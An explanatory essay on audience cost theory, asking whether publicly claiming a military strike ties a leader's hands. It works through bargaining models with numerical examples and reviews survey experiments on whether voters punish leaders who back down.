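# Audience Costs and Publicly Acknowledged Force: Does Owning an Attack Make a Threat Credible?

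## What a public claim of force commits a leader to

In the study of international relations, audience cost theory is an explanation of why governments sometimes believe each other's threats. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers for backing down from a public commitment, beyond any he would have suffered had he never made it. A president who lets a friendly country fall to an invader may lose support in any case. If he had publicly promised to stop the invasion, he loses more, and only the additional loss is an audience cost. According to the theory, rivals can foresee this damage, so they take a public commitment more seriously than a private remark.

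Scholars built the theory around threats, such as ultimatums and promises to defend an ally. But governments also have to decide what to say about attacks they have already carried out. Acknowledged force is an attack that the responsible government publicly claims, while unacknowledged force is one that it denies or will not confirm, even if others suspect or know who did it. It isn't obvious that the theory also applies to acknowledged force, because a leader who claims an attack has not explicitly promised anything.

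### Why a bare threat proves little

Suppose a government warns that it will fight for an island. The government knows its own resolve, meaning its willingness to fight rather than concede, but its rival has to guess. A government with strong resolve will issue the warning, but so will one with none, because the warning carries no penalty and might work. The rival therefore learns nothing about the government's resolve from the warning.

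The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, added that some governments threaten sincerely and then change their minds when it is time to act, so even a sincere threat is weak evidence that a government will follow through. Some threats are credible on their own. Nobody doubts, for example, that American troops would defend California. A threat to fight is harder to believe when a sensible government might decide to give up what is at stake.

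Scholars call such statements, which carry no direct penalty, "cheap talk". Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, points to work on how cheap talk can still convey information, for instance because a state wants to keep a reputation for honest bargaining. Between bitter enemies, though, it often conveys little.

The usual remedy is to send a message that a bluffer would be unwilling to send. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of doing this, and most later work starts from his distinction.

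Tying hands means making a commitment credible by creating a penalty that the leader suffers only if he later backs down. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would have left him $3,000 ahead before the bet but would now leave him $2,000 behind, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can see that. If the seller gives in, the bet costs the buyer nothing. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) recounts Fearon's military example, President Clinton's mobilization for an intervention in Haiti, which was so large that it created heavy audience costs for calling off the intervention.

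Sinking costs means signaling resolve by spending something at once, whatever happens later. The classic everyday example is the economist Michael Spence's model of education as a signal to employers. In the model, a degree doesn't make graduates any better at their work, but it is harder for weak candidates to earn than for strong ones, so employers can learn something from it. The military example is again mobilizing troops, this time because the government spends the money whether or not there is a war. A government that cared little about the island would probably not have spent it.

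Mobilization falls under both headings because real signals nearly always combine the two. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that a state that mobilizes pays for it regardless of the outcome and also improves its chances of winning, which makes it more willing to fight. The second effect ties the state's hands and doesn't depend on what voters think. Quek adds that a government will also incur audience costs unless it mobilizes in perfect secrecy. Strikes combine both kinds of signal as well.

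### From Schelling to Fearon

The house buyer gains by giving up a freedom. Schelling's 1956 essay is largely about this paradox, that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. He also saw that a government can readily use its own public in place of the man who takes the bet. He observed that national representatives often enter talks after making statements meant to rouse the public against any concession. If they can arrange for critics to accuse them of appeasement over every small compromise, they make themselves unable to compromise.

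The seller of the house could get around the bet by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and still get the higher price. Schelling noted that bets with many people would make this much harder. A commitment to the public has the same advantage, because a foreign government would struggle to buy off an electorate.

Schelling attached conditions that bear directly on claimed attacks. The method works only if people know both the original position and the outcome. If either stays secret, the leader can retreat unnoticed. Schelling also warned that a negotiator may commit to a position that the other side is unable to concede, leaving both with stalemate or breakdown. He suspected that democratic and totalitarian governments would differ in how well they could tie themselves to public opinion.

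By the 1960s, Schelling thought the main purpose of Congress's 1955 resolution on the defense of Formosa, now Taiwan, was to create an obligation in front of the Chinese and the Soviets, who would then know that Washington could not back out without an intolerable loss of prestige. He held that the reputation that counted was the one with Soviet leaders. Losing standing with a rival is different from incurring an audience cost at home, though a single retreat can bring both.

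Fearon (1994) developed a theory of domestic audience costs in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He modeled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader decides, moment by moment, whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience costs of backing down grow as the public confrontation continues. A leader with little resolve therefore has reason to back down early, so each side learns something about the other's resolve when the other has not backed down.

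In Fearon's model, once a crisis has begun, who gives way depends on the relative size of the two sides' audience costs. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, while observable military strength and national interests have no direct effect. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. Political scientists have argued ever since about whether voters really punish leaders for backing down and whether rivals take this into account.

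*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) reduces the mechanism to a leader's choice between fighting and backing down after a rival resists a threat. If the rival thinks the leader would rather fight than face humiliation at home, it believes the threat, and it gives in if the disputed issue is not worth a war.

The same comparison explains lock-in, the point at which backing down would be worse for a leader than fighting, so he fights even when a settlement was possible. He avoids war if the rival gives way in time, but if the rival misjudges him or has also made public vows, he goes to war over something he might have let go at the start.

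### What is left to threaten after a strike

Once a government has bombed and destroyed a neighbor's missile plant, nobody can call its bluff about that attack, because it has already carried it out.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguishes brute force, which takes or destroys what it is aimed at, from coercion, which gets people to change their behavior. Coercion works through the prospect of "more damage to come". Wrecking the plant delays the missiles even if the target never finds out who did it, but the target will be persuaded not to rebuild only if it expects another raid. So the threat in a strike concerns only future attacks, and an audience cost can attach only to that threat.

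A leader who has claimed the strike can still back down later, and the target may give him several occasions to do so, for instance by rebuilding. If he told the country that the plant was dangerous enough to bomb, he has to explain why he is leaving the new one standing. The reason he gave for the strike matters a good deal. Schelling's bargaining essay argues that commitments hold better when they rest on a principle, because a negotiator who retreats then discredits the principle as well. A leader who says "we will not live next to these missiles" has therefore committed himself more firmly than one who says only that his aircraft hit a building.

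A leader may also want to settle for less than he demanded. Suppose he claimed a strike as a step towards ending the target's missile program, and six months later the target offers to cap its number of missiles. He could have presented the cap as a diplomatic success if he had kept quiet about the strike, but now he has to explain why he accepted a cap after saying the strike was meant to help end the program.

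Retaliation is probably the worst of these tests. If the attacker stops after the target hits back, he appears to have stopped because the retaliation hurt. Schelling made a similar point about the American troops who landed in Lebanon in 1958, arguing that it is harder to retreat than not to land in the first place. Some survey evidence is consistent with this. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, cites a finding by Tomz that audience costs are larger when a country backs down after the fighting has started, and a government that has claimed an air strike has already started fighting.

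The leader's critics infer these commitments from what he did and said, not from a spoken promise, so he can dispute them. Schelling warned that an opponent who sees a loophole in a commitment will expect whoever made it to use the loophole. When the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments decided that their obligations to the city did not require them to knock it down. They were able to maintain that interpretation, though it disappointed allies.

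The strike itself does carry information. The attacker has used up munitions, risked pilots and exposed himself to reprisal, and he can't undo any of that. A government indifferent to the missiles would be unlikely to attack. The strike is therefore a sunk cost, but only partly, because Fearon defined a pure sunk cost as one that leaves the later choice between fighting and giving way unchanged, and a raid that destroys air defenses makes the next raid easier. Slantchev makes the same point about mobilization.

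But the target can learn all of this without any announcement if its intelligence service works out who sent the aircraft. Otherwise, it can at least learn who attacked from the claim. When the target already knows, a claim mainly adds an audience at home and abroad that knows the leader's position and can watch whether he keeps to it. So if acknowledgment adds credibility beyond what the bombing already has, it probably does so by tying hands.

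### Denial, silence and two kinds of claim

How much an attack commits a leader depends on what he says afterwards. He can deny it, stay silent, claim it without saying more, or claim it and attach a condition or an end point.

A leader who denies the attack risks his reputation for honesty. If the lie is exposed he will be punished for it, perhaps severely, but he can leave the rebuilt plant alone without breaking his word to anyone. He makes no public demand of the target, whose government is free to blame a gas leak. He can still make demands privately. Trager mentions research by Shuhei Kurizaki on how states make threats in private to avoid arousing the public of the country they are threatening. A denied attack followed by a private message would serve the same purpose.

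Silence is even less risky than denial, since nobody can catch the leader in a lie. But he loses some control over what is at stake. If his ministers hint to reporters that he ordered the attack and everyone treats it as his, voters may judge him as if he had claimed it. He makes no public demand, and the target's government can choose how forcefully to accuse him.

A leader who claims an attack without saying what comes next stakes some of his reputation for firmness, but on terms so vague that both his critics and his defenders can find support in them. His demand on the target is just as vague, and pairing it with a public claim looks unwise, because the target's public knows who attacked them and may want a response, while their government has no stated way to make the attacks stop. In Schelling's account, coercion requires the victim to know what the attacker wants and to believe that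 complying will end the pain.

The target of a publicly acknowledged action may still be able to avoid retaliating. On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba in a televised speech directed at the Soviet Union. The Soviet reply the next day called the blockade piracy and treated it as an affront to Cuba. Schelling reads this wording as an attempt to avoid being obliged to respond with force. Such a reply would have been much harder for a government whose citizens had been killed in an air strike.

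A leader may attach a condition to the claim, as in "We destroyed the plant, and we will destroy the next one if you build it." This comes closest to the threats that audience cost theory was made to explain. It meets Schelling's requirement of publicity because everyone knows the commitment and will be able to see whether the leader kept it. The target knows what to do, but it has to do it publicly, and its leaders may find that complying looks like surrender.

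Announcing an end point commits a leader to less. If he says the operation has met its aims and is over, he has described stopping as success, so he can stop without backing down. He asks the target only to let the matter end there. Many statements both warn about next time and declare this operation finished, which makes it hard to tell how far the speaker has committed himself.

### Two claims that can both be true

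Acknowledging an attack is said to make the attacker's next threat more credible, and also to make retreat harder for the attacker or for both sides. Audience cost theory predicts both effects together, though people tend to argue for one against the other. The cost of backing down makes the threat credible to the rival and also makes it hard for the leader to retreat. Fearon's 1997 model produces both effects. Leaders in it do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands carries a greater risk of war.

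When an attacker publicly claims a bombing, the target's leader has not yet committed to anything, so strictly speaking he faces no audience cost for letting it pass, although he does face an angry public. Once he vows revenge to satisfy that public, he faces an audience cost for backing down, and both leaders then have less room to do so.

The first claim is also hard to test because a rival that goes quiet after a claimed strike may have been deterred by the bombing alone. A fair test would compare a claimed strike with the same strike left unclaimed, but such pairs are rare.

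## The theory worked through with numbers

Audience cost theory predicts both better deterrence and less room to retreat, but it is hard to tell which effect is larger without numbers. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) compare tying hands with sinking costs in a game simple enough to work through by hand. Only one of the two states in the game faces audience costs.

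A defender holds something, say an island, that a challenger wants. Only the defender knows how much the island is worth to it. First the defender sends a signal, which may be a public vow to fight. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If it does, the defender either fights or concedes the island.

The island is worth ω to the defender and v to the challenger, and the defender wins a war with probability p. War costs the defender c and the challenger k. The vow creates an audience cost s.

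| What happens | Defender gets | Challenger gets |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | ω | 0 |
| Challenge, defender concedes | −s | v |
| Challenge, defender fights | pω − c | (1 − p)v − k |

The audience cost appears only in the row where the defender concedes. A sunk cost would come off its payoff in all three rows.

In one of the paper's examples, the island is worth 0.8 to a weak defender and 3 to a resolved one. "Weak" refers only to resolve, since either kind would win a war 60% of the time. War costs the defender 1.5 and the challenger 0.4. The island's value to the challenger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.5. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

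### Locking in the weak defender

A resolved defender expects 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 from fighting. Without a vow, it would get 0 from conceding, so it fights. A weak defender expects 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 from fighting, so it concedes.

If the weak defender has made a vow, conceding carries an audience cost of s. The defender is locked in once s reaches 1.02, the point at which fighting is no worse than conceding. This threshold is higher than the value of the island to this defender, which is 0.8. It also rises one for one with the cost of war, so when war would be ruinous, locking in a weak leader takes a very large audience cost.

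A challenger sure of a fight expects a payoff of 0.4v − 0.4, which is positive only if v is above 1. Values from 1 to 1.5 make up a third of the range, so one challenger in three is undeterrable, meaning it wants the island enough to go ahead even when sure the defender will fight. A challenger sure of a concession always goes ahead.

Sawada and colleagues state their results for any odds that the defender is resolved. To get definite figures, we add our own assumption that the odds are even.

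If signals separate the two kinds of defender, the challenger knows which kind it faces. It always challenges a weak defender, which concedes. It challenges a resolved defender only if it is undeterrable, which is true one time in three, and then there is a war. The chance of a challenge is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/3 = 2/3, and the chance of war is ½ × 1/3 = 1/6.

If both kinds of defender have locked themselves in, only undeterrable challengers go ahead, so the chance of a challenge falls to 1/3. Every challenge now leads to war, so the chance of war is also 1/3. Compared with separation, lock-in halves the chance of a challenge but doubles the chance of war. All the additional wars involve weak defenders that would otherwise have given up the island to an undeterrable challenger.

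A weak defender would still make the vow. It keeps the island two times in three and fights at a loss one time in three, for an expected payoff of 2/3 × 0.8 − 1/3 × 1.02, or about 0.19. Without the vow it gets nothing. The vow is therefore worth making, even though the leader will sometimes regret it.

Lock-in looks better when the alternative is no signal. A challenger that has learned nothing puts the chance of a fight at one half and expects a payoff of ½ × (0.4v − 0.4) + ½ × v, or 0.7v − 0.2. That is positive for any v above about 0.29, so 81% of challengers go ahead. Half of them face a resolved defender, so the chance of war is about 40%. A vow strong enough to lock in both kinds of defender therefore causes more war than perfect information would but less than no signal, so whether public commitments cause or prevent wars depends on the alternative.

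### Small vows and eager challengers

Many vows will fall short of the lock-in point. With these values, the defender can create an audience cost of at most 0.6, which is too little to make a weak defender fight, but a weak defender can still bluff.

If challengers believed every vow, a weak defender that bluffed would gain 2/3 × 0.8 and lose 1/3 × 0.6, an average gain of 0.33. So it would bluff, and challengers would stop believing every vow. The two sides settle where bluffing breaks even. With even odds, the paper's formulas imply that the weak defender vows in two cases out of nine and the challenger goes ahead after four vows out of seven. The bluffer then keeps the island three times in seven and incurs the audience cost four times in seven, so its average gain (3/7 × 0.8) equals its average loss (4/7 × 0.6).

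The chance of war is ½ × 4/7, or about 29%, compared with 17% when signals separate the two kinds. The additional wars, unlike those caused by lock-in, come from challengers that suspected a bluff and tested a resolved defender they would have left alone had they known it was resolved.

Very small audience costs are worse still. At 0.1, every weak defender makes the vow, so the challenger learns nothing from it and the chance of war returns to 40%. The defender is also slightly worse off than if it could not make vows, because weak defenders lose 0.1 whenever a challenger calls their bluff. A leader who claims an air strike in terms vague enough to disown later may well face audience costs this small.

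A large audience cost can also separate the two kinds of defender without causing additional war. In another of the paper's examples, the island may be worth up to 2.5 to the challenger, and 60% of challengers are undeterrable. A weak defender that locked itself in would expect 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.02, or about −0.29, so it would rather stay quiet and lose the island. Bluffing is also worse than staying quiet once the audience cost reaches 0.53, so only resolved defenders make the vow. If the defender is equally likely to be resolved or weak, the chance of war is 30%, the same as if the resolved defender had signaled by sinking costs, and no defender incurs the audience cost.

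Vows add no wars when challengers are hardest to deter, because a weak leader won't bind himself to fight if he expects to have to do it. He is tempted to make a vow when it will probably deter the challenger, but sometimes it fails and leads to a war he didn't want.

### A rule fixed in advance

Signaling resolve through sunk costs never commits anyone to fight, but it requires heavy spending. If challengers' valuations again run up to 1.5, a weak defender that passed for a resolved one would gain 2/3 × 0.8, or 0.53, so a resolved defender has to spend at least that much to make imitation pointless.

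Sawada and colleagues propose a less costly way to signal. Before the government knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it commits to a rule for how it will signal once it finds out. For instance, it might commit to holding an exercise costing 0.1 if it turns out to be resolved and none if it turns out to be weak. The rule binds only its signal, so it can still choose to fight or concede. Because a weak government can't choose to hold the exercise, the exercise has to be visible but no longer has to be costly enough to deter imitation.

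The better rule can also be the reverse, where the weak government holds the exercise and doing nothing signals resolve. Suppose the government is 80% likely to be resolved and loses 0.1 by holding the exercise. The average loss is 0.08 if resolved governments hold it, but only 0.02 if weak ones do.

With challengers' valuations up to 1.5 and even odds, the options compare as follows.

| Defender's signal | Chance of a challenge | Chance of war | Defender's average payoff |
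|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 40% | 0.48 |
| Vow with an audience cost of 0.6 | 74% | 29% | 0.73 |
| Sunk cost of 0.53 | 67% | 17% | 0.78 |
| Sunk cost of 0.1 under a fixed rule | 67% | 17% | 1.00 |
| Vow with an audience cost of 1.02 or more | 33% | 33% | 1.15 |

The defender does best with a large vow, even though that doubles the risk of war compared with sunk costs. If the defender can't make a large vow, it does best with the fixed rule.

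The rule works only if the rival believes the government can't break it, because a government that discovers it is weak could lose 0.1 by holding the exercise and gain 0.53 from being mistaken for a resolved one. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws or automated systems, and point to American alert levels as a partial precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Soviets would notice any reduction in readiness, and that the bomber alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. But alert levels respond to threats, and it is much easier to write a law about a detected missile launch than about how much a president cares about an island. The paper leaves the case where a government can override its own rule to later work.

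The method is also not much help to a leader deciding whether to claim an attack. Sawada and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country binding itself to make only certain public statements in given circumstances.

### When neither side can retreat

So far the challenger has been able to back down without penalty. A government whose territory has just been bombed usually can't, because its own public is watching too. Fearon (1994) puts both sides in this position, in a contest of endurance he called a political war of attrition. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) restates that contest with formulas that are easy to solve.

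In this invented example, two states, A and B, each value a prize at 10, and each would lose 6 by going to war. Each week of public confrontation adds 3 to A's audience cost and 2 to B's. After two weeks, A would lose 6 by backing down, as much as it would lose by fighting. B reaches the same point after three weeks.

If each side knows that the other would prefer to back down early, there is no crisis. B can see that A will never yield after the second week. B would then have to choose between a war and a retreat whose audience cost rises every day, so it concedes immediately. A wins only because its audience cost grows faster.

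Crises last because governments are unsure about each other. If each government has a 10% chance of being a stubborn kind that will never back down, B still concedes immediately 84% of the time under Özyurt's formulas. Otherwise both sides hold out, each hoping the other will quit.

The longer A holds on, the more it loses if it backs down. After one week A has built up an audience cost of 3, and each further week adds another 3. If B quits, A gains the prize of 10 and avoids the audience cost of 3, for a total of 13. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if B is quitting at a rate of at least about 3/13, or 23% a week. Governments that are willing to quit tend to do so early, so a rival that is still holding on after a week is more likely to be stubborn than it was at the start.

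There is a 7% chance that both sides are still holding out after two weeks. By then B is certainly stubborn, because any other B would have quit. A learns this too late, because it would now rather fight than back down. In about 6% of all cases, an A that was willing to back down at the start ends up attacking. In the remaining 1%, both governments are stubborn, and in Özyurt's version they hold out indefinitely.

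In Fearon's own version, each government knows its own cost of war but not its rival's, and no government is stubborn from the start. A government never backs down if its cost of war is lower than the audience cost it will have built up by the end of the contest. A's audience cost grows faster than B's, so A is more likely to be such a government, and B is more likely to back down.

In Fearon's model, being able to create higher audience costs always helps. Özyurt found an exception. In the example, B has the advantage if the chance of stubbornness is above 62.5%. Because A's costs mount so quickly, B has to quit at a faster rate than A to keep A willing to wait. When B doesn't quit, A therefore becomes convinced sooner that B is stubborn, so A gives way at the start.

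Özyurt also found that how fast audience costs grow matters separately from how large they are. Between states whose audience costs grow equally fast, the one that starts from a higher level always has the advantage, while faster growth can help or hurt. If this carries over to claimed strikes, a leader is better off creating high audience costs with one clear statement than repeating and hardening the vow every day for a month.

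A state that expects its rivals to give way also has a reason to start more disputes. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated each country's audience costs using a model in which states confront each other repeatedly. They found that higher audience costs encourage a state to start disputes, because they help it stand firm, which pushes its opponent to back down. Calculations that begin with a crisis already under way leave this effect out.

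### Vows that cannot both be kept

In the war of attrition one side gets the whole prize, but real governments can often divide what they are fighting over. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, show that being able to divide the prize may not make war easier to avoid, even when neither side has private information. Each leader in their model uses public commitments to get a better deal, and when both do so, war becomes possible.

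In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, two states dispute 100 square miles of land. Each expects to win half of it in a war but to suffer losses equivalent to 10 square miles, so war is worth 40 to each of them. Both would prefer an even split to war. One leader then vows to accept no less than 55, and he would suffer an audience cost of 20 if he took less. The other leader can have 45 peacefully or 40 by fighting, so he takes the 45. By making the vow, the first leader gets five square miles more than he would have from an even split.

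If both leaders make this vow, no peaceful division is better than war for both of them. At least one has to accept less than 55, which leaves him with less than 35 after the audience cost, while war would give him 40. They therefore fight, even though each side knows all of this about the other.

In this example, whoever speaks second does better by keeping quiet and taking 45. The danger is that both commit before either hears the other, or that the second leader's public won't let him stay quiet. Air strikes on a country's territory are quite likely to have that effect on its public. Tarar and Leventoğlu conclude that leaders have good reason to negotiate in secret.

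Leaders may also have good reason to threaten in secret, even though a private threat doesn't tie their hands. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a threatener and a target that each have a domestic audience. It finds that private threats can work despite their limited credibility, because the target can concede without anyone seeing.

Suppose the target has a weapons program worth 10 to it, and an attack would leave it at −4. Giving up the program quietly leaves it at 0, but giving it up in response to a public ultimatum leaves it at −6, because the country is furious with its leaders. If the public threat is completely credible, the target prefers −4 to −6, so it defies the threat and the result is war. If the threat is private instead, and the target thinks it only 80% likely to be genuine, defiance is worth 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 10, or −1.2. That is worse than the 0 it gets by giving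 up the program quietly, so the target gives in.

In this example, the target still defies the private threat if it thinks the threat is less than about 71% likely to be genuine. An attacker that has just bombed something may already have that much credibility, even if it never claims the attack in public.

### Whether voters should want to punish retreat

All these calculations take the audience cost as given, but voters have to impose it, and it isn't clear why they would. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz pointed out that bluffing is sometimes a good strategy, and asked why voters would punish a leader for getting caught at it.

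In *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2019) worked out which punishments would serve voters best. In their model, a leader can leave a territorial division alone or start a crisis by demanding more. If he starts a crisis, the rival can offer a new division, and the leader either settles or fights. The leader knows more than anyone else about his chance of winning. War also hurts him less than it hurts the public, so he is too willing to fight. Voters decide how likely he is to keep office after leaving the division alone, after settling and after fighting.

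The best choice for voters depends on the cost of war, measured here for each country as a share of the land. Suppose the land is evenly divided at the start and the leader feels half of the public's cost. If voters cannot judge the details of a settlement, the following set of re-election chances is one of the best for them.

| Cost of war to each country | Leader left things alone | Started a crisis and settled | Started a crisis and fought |
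|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 80% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 55% | 70% |

In both rows, a leader who starts a crisis and settles does worse than one who leaves things alone. Ashworth and Ramsay find this holds whatever the cost of war, because otherwise leaders with poor chances in a war would start crises just to get an offer. So their answer to Schultz is that voters should punish some bluffs without wanting to eliminate bluffing. Leaders still sometimes start a crisis and back down under the best arrangement.

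Whether voters should also make settling worse for the leader than fighting depends on how much harm war does. When it does little harm, voters do better by punishing war slightly more, to restrain a leader who is too willing to fight. He then starts a crisis if his chance of winning is above 60%, and fights if it is above 80%. When war does great harm, voters do better by punishing settlement more. The leader then refuses poor offers, and the rival, which also fears such a war, avoids it by offering him 95% of the land.

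Lock-in depends on this second comparison. A leader in the top row of the table incurs an audience cost in the ordinary sense, since he would have been safer had he never started the crisis. But he would be even less safe if he fought, so his voters give him no reason to go to war. Evidence that voters rate leaders who threaten and then retreat lower than leaders who stayed out is therefore not enough to show that public threats lock leaders in.

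If voters can see and judge the terms of a settlement, they can do even better by threatening to punish the leader for accepting less than a certain share. The leader then refuses anything less, the rival offers enough, and voters never have to carry out the threat. Historians would find no leaders who lost office over a bad settlement, even though the fear of losing office had decided the outcome.

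All of this describes what voters would want to commit to before a crisis. Ashworth and Ramsay assume that voters keep that commitment afterwards, when punishing the leader can no longer improve the settlement.

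## Do citizens punish leaders who back down? Survey experiments

Voters may not punish leaders who back down the way the models assume, and it is hard to tell from history whether they do. The more severely leaders expect to be punished for backing down, the more they avoid empty threats, so historians rarely see the harshest punishment. The leaders who did bluff and back down were probably those who faced the least risk of punishment at home.

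Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by describing a hypothetical crisis and randomly varying how the president handled it. Scholars disagreed about what such a test would find. Some expected voters to disapprove of an empty threat. Others expected no reaction, either because voters understand that bluffing can be sensible or because they care only about how a crisis ends. A few thought voters might reward a leader for trying something before backing down.

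Tomz surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults online in 2004. They all read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbor. He randomly varied the attacker's type of government, motives and military strength, and whether the invasion would affect America's safety and economy, so that the result wouldn't depend on the details of one crisis. Some respondents then read that the president stayed out, while others read that he threatened to use force and didn't follow through. Both stories ended with the attacker taking over its neighbor.

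Of the people who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president had handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that he stayed out. The audience cost is the difference of 16 percentage points, with a margin of error from 10 to 22. About half of those who read about the empty threat did not disapprove of how he handled it.

### Stopping after force has been used

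In other versions of the story, the president made a show of force or actually used force before backing down, and in the most serious versions there were American casualties. Tomz found that the audience cost rose with the level of escalation. But the rise seems to come from the fighting, since Trager and Lynn Vavreck point out that a show of force did not detectably add to the audience cost of a verbal threat.

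This pattern doesn't fit Fearon's war of attrition very well, because in that model the costs mount before anyone uses force. For claimed attacks, though, the jump at the first use of force is the important part. If the American result carries over, a leader who has claimed an air strike has more to lose by stopping than one who has only made a threat.

British voters seem to react the other way. In *Audience Costs among the British Public*, Davies and Johns (2013) ran a similar experiment with 2,235 people in Britain. They varied how far the prime minister escalated before backing down, what kind of crisis he faced and what he said about it. Respondents punished him for a failed bluff, but escalating first didn't increase the punishment, and a limited use of force tended to reduce it. According to Davies and Johns, respondents saw limited force followed by a retreat as a more consistent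 strategy.

A leader who bombs a target and then stops may be in more trouble at home than one who only made threats, or in less. Nobody has settled which, though there are several plausible reasons the two cases might differ.

Voters may judge the use of force against different standards. Suppose a leader promises to drive out an invader, bombs one airfield and then stops. Voters who compare the bombing with the promise think he started a fight and abandoned it, while those who compare it with doing nothing think he kept at least part of his word. Both groups care about consistency. The Americans seem to have reasoned more like the first group and the British more like the second.

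National power could explain why. Americans may expect their president to be able to finish what he starts, while few Britons would expect their country to expel an invading army alone. If so, British voters may have thought the prime minister had promised only a limited strike. This is a guess, and testing it would require giving both publics the same scenario.

The type of crisis is a better candidate, because Davies and Johns varied it and found that it strongly affected how people judged bluffing in general and whether they thought it wise to escalate before backing down. All of Tomz's respondents read about an invasion, where it is obvious whether the president's action worked because the invader either leaves or stays. When a government only wants to punish a rival or destroy a particular building, a single raid can plausibly count as completing the task.

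Casualties could matter too. Some of the American respondents read that their own side had suffered losses before the president backed down, which makes a retreat look like a waste of lives. A leader who fires missiles from a distance is less likely to face that complaint.

Another possibility is that voters generally forgive tough policies that fail, which would benefit a prime minister who used some force before giving up. A later experiment by Davies and Johns suggests this. It found that the public had more sympathy for failed hawkish policies than for failed inducements, meaning offers of something the rival wants. It is less clear why Americans would not be as forgiving.

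If the results differ mainly because of the type of crisis, then which result applies to a leader who claims a strike depends largely on the purpose he gives for it. A leader who promised only to destroy a missile plant resembles the British prime minister, while one who promised to end the missile program is closer to Tomz's president.

Both experiments provide only indirect evidence about acknowledging an attack. In each, the leader failed to carry out a threat, whereas a government that claims a surprise attack may not have made any threat beforehand. Neither experiment compared a strike that the leader claimed with the same strike when the leader denied it.

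### What voters are objecting to

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that the usual comparison mixes up two reasons voters may disapprove of a leader who threatens force and backs down. An inconsistency cost is public disapproval of a leader for saying one thing and doing another, while a belligerence cost is public disapproval of a leader for threatening or using force at all. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two costs depends a great deal on who the leader's supporters are.

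Only the inconsistency cost can give a leader a reason to carry out a threat. Suppose 60% of voters approve of a leader who stays out, 50% approve of one who threatens and then fights, and 40% approve of one who threatens and then backs down. The usual experiment compares staying out with backing down, so it would measure an audience cost of 20 points. But the leader lost 10 of those points by making the threat and can't get them back by fighting, so only the other 10 give him a reason to follow through.

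A belligerence cost therefore works like a sunk cost. If a leader's supporters are mostly doves, most of his loss of support may come on the day he claims an air strike. Those supporters are unlikely to object later if the plant is rebuilt and he doesn't strike it again.

If voters dislike broken commitments as such, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Abraham Lincoln did something like this in 1861. He said in his inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, and by the end of June he was planning an offensive into Virginia. To test this, Levy, McKoy and colleagues surveyed 2,226 Americans in the summer of 2014 for *Backing Out or Backing In?*, using a story close to Tomz's in which the president could break his word in either direction.

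| What the president said | What he then did | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US would stay out | Sent forces | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent forces, citing new information | 51% |
| The US would send forces if the attack continued | Sent forces | 53% |
| The US would send forces if the attack continued | Sent none | 29% |
| The US would send forces if the attack continued | Sent none, citing new information | 65% |

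About 370 people read each version, so each percentage could be off by around five points. The president's rating was 22 points lower after an empty threat than after staying out as promised. The gap in Tomz's experiment was 16 points, but the difference between the two results is within the margin of error. The president's rating was 12 points lower when he broke a promise to stay out than when he threatened force and used it. Voters in this experiment disliked inconsistency in either direction, though they minded an empty threat more.

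The table also gives a rough idea of the belligerence cost. Approval was 53% for a president who threatened force and used it, and 51% for one who stayed out, so the average respondent did not seem to hold the threat or the war against the president. On these numbers, nearly all the damage from an empty threat came from failing to carry it out. This counts against the view that inconsistency matters less than earlier experiments suggested. But these are averages, and hawks who liked the intervention may have offset doves who didn't.

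The 12-point audience cost matters for leaders who claim responsibility for a strike and announce that the operation is over. The announcement makes it easier to stop, but it is also a kind of promise to stay out. If the target rebuilds and the leader bombs it again, he has gone back on what he said. The experiment suggests voters would mind this less than an empty threat.

Levy and colleagues also asked respondents to judge the president and the consequences for the country. Compared with staying out, an empty threat made people over 30 percentage points more likely to call the president incompetent. It also made them more likely, by similar margins, to think that he had hurt America's reputation and that other countries would be unlikely to believe his future threats and promises. When he broke a promise to stay out, doubts about future promises again rose by more than 30 points, but the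 share calling him incompetent rose by only 8, and there was little sign of concern about America's reputation.

Voters who don't object to bluffing may still disapprove of a president whose threat fails, because he misjudged either his rival or his own willingness to fight. In *What Is the Mechanism Underlying Audience Costs?* (2019), Nomikos and Sambanis argued that the standard scenarios confuse this with punishment for inconsistency, so some of the measured disapproval reflects judgments of the leader's competence. When Tomz asked respondents why they disapproved, 72% cited the president saying one thing and doing another. The figure drops to 61% without those who thought he was incompetent for misreading the situation.

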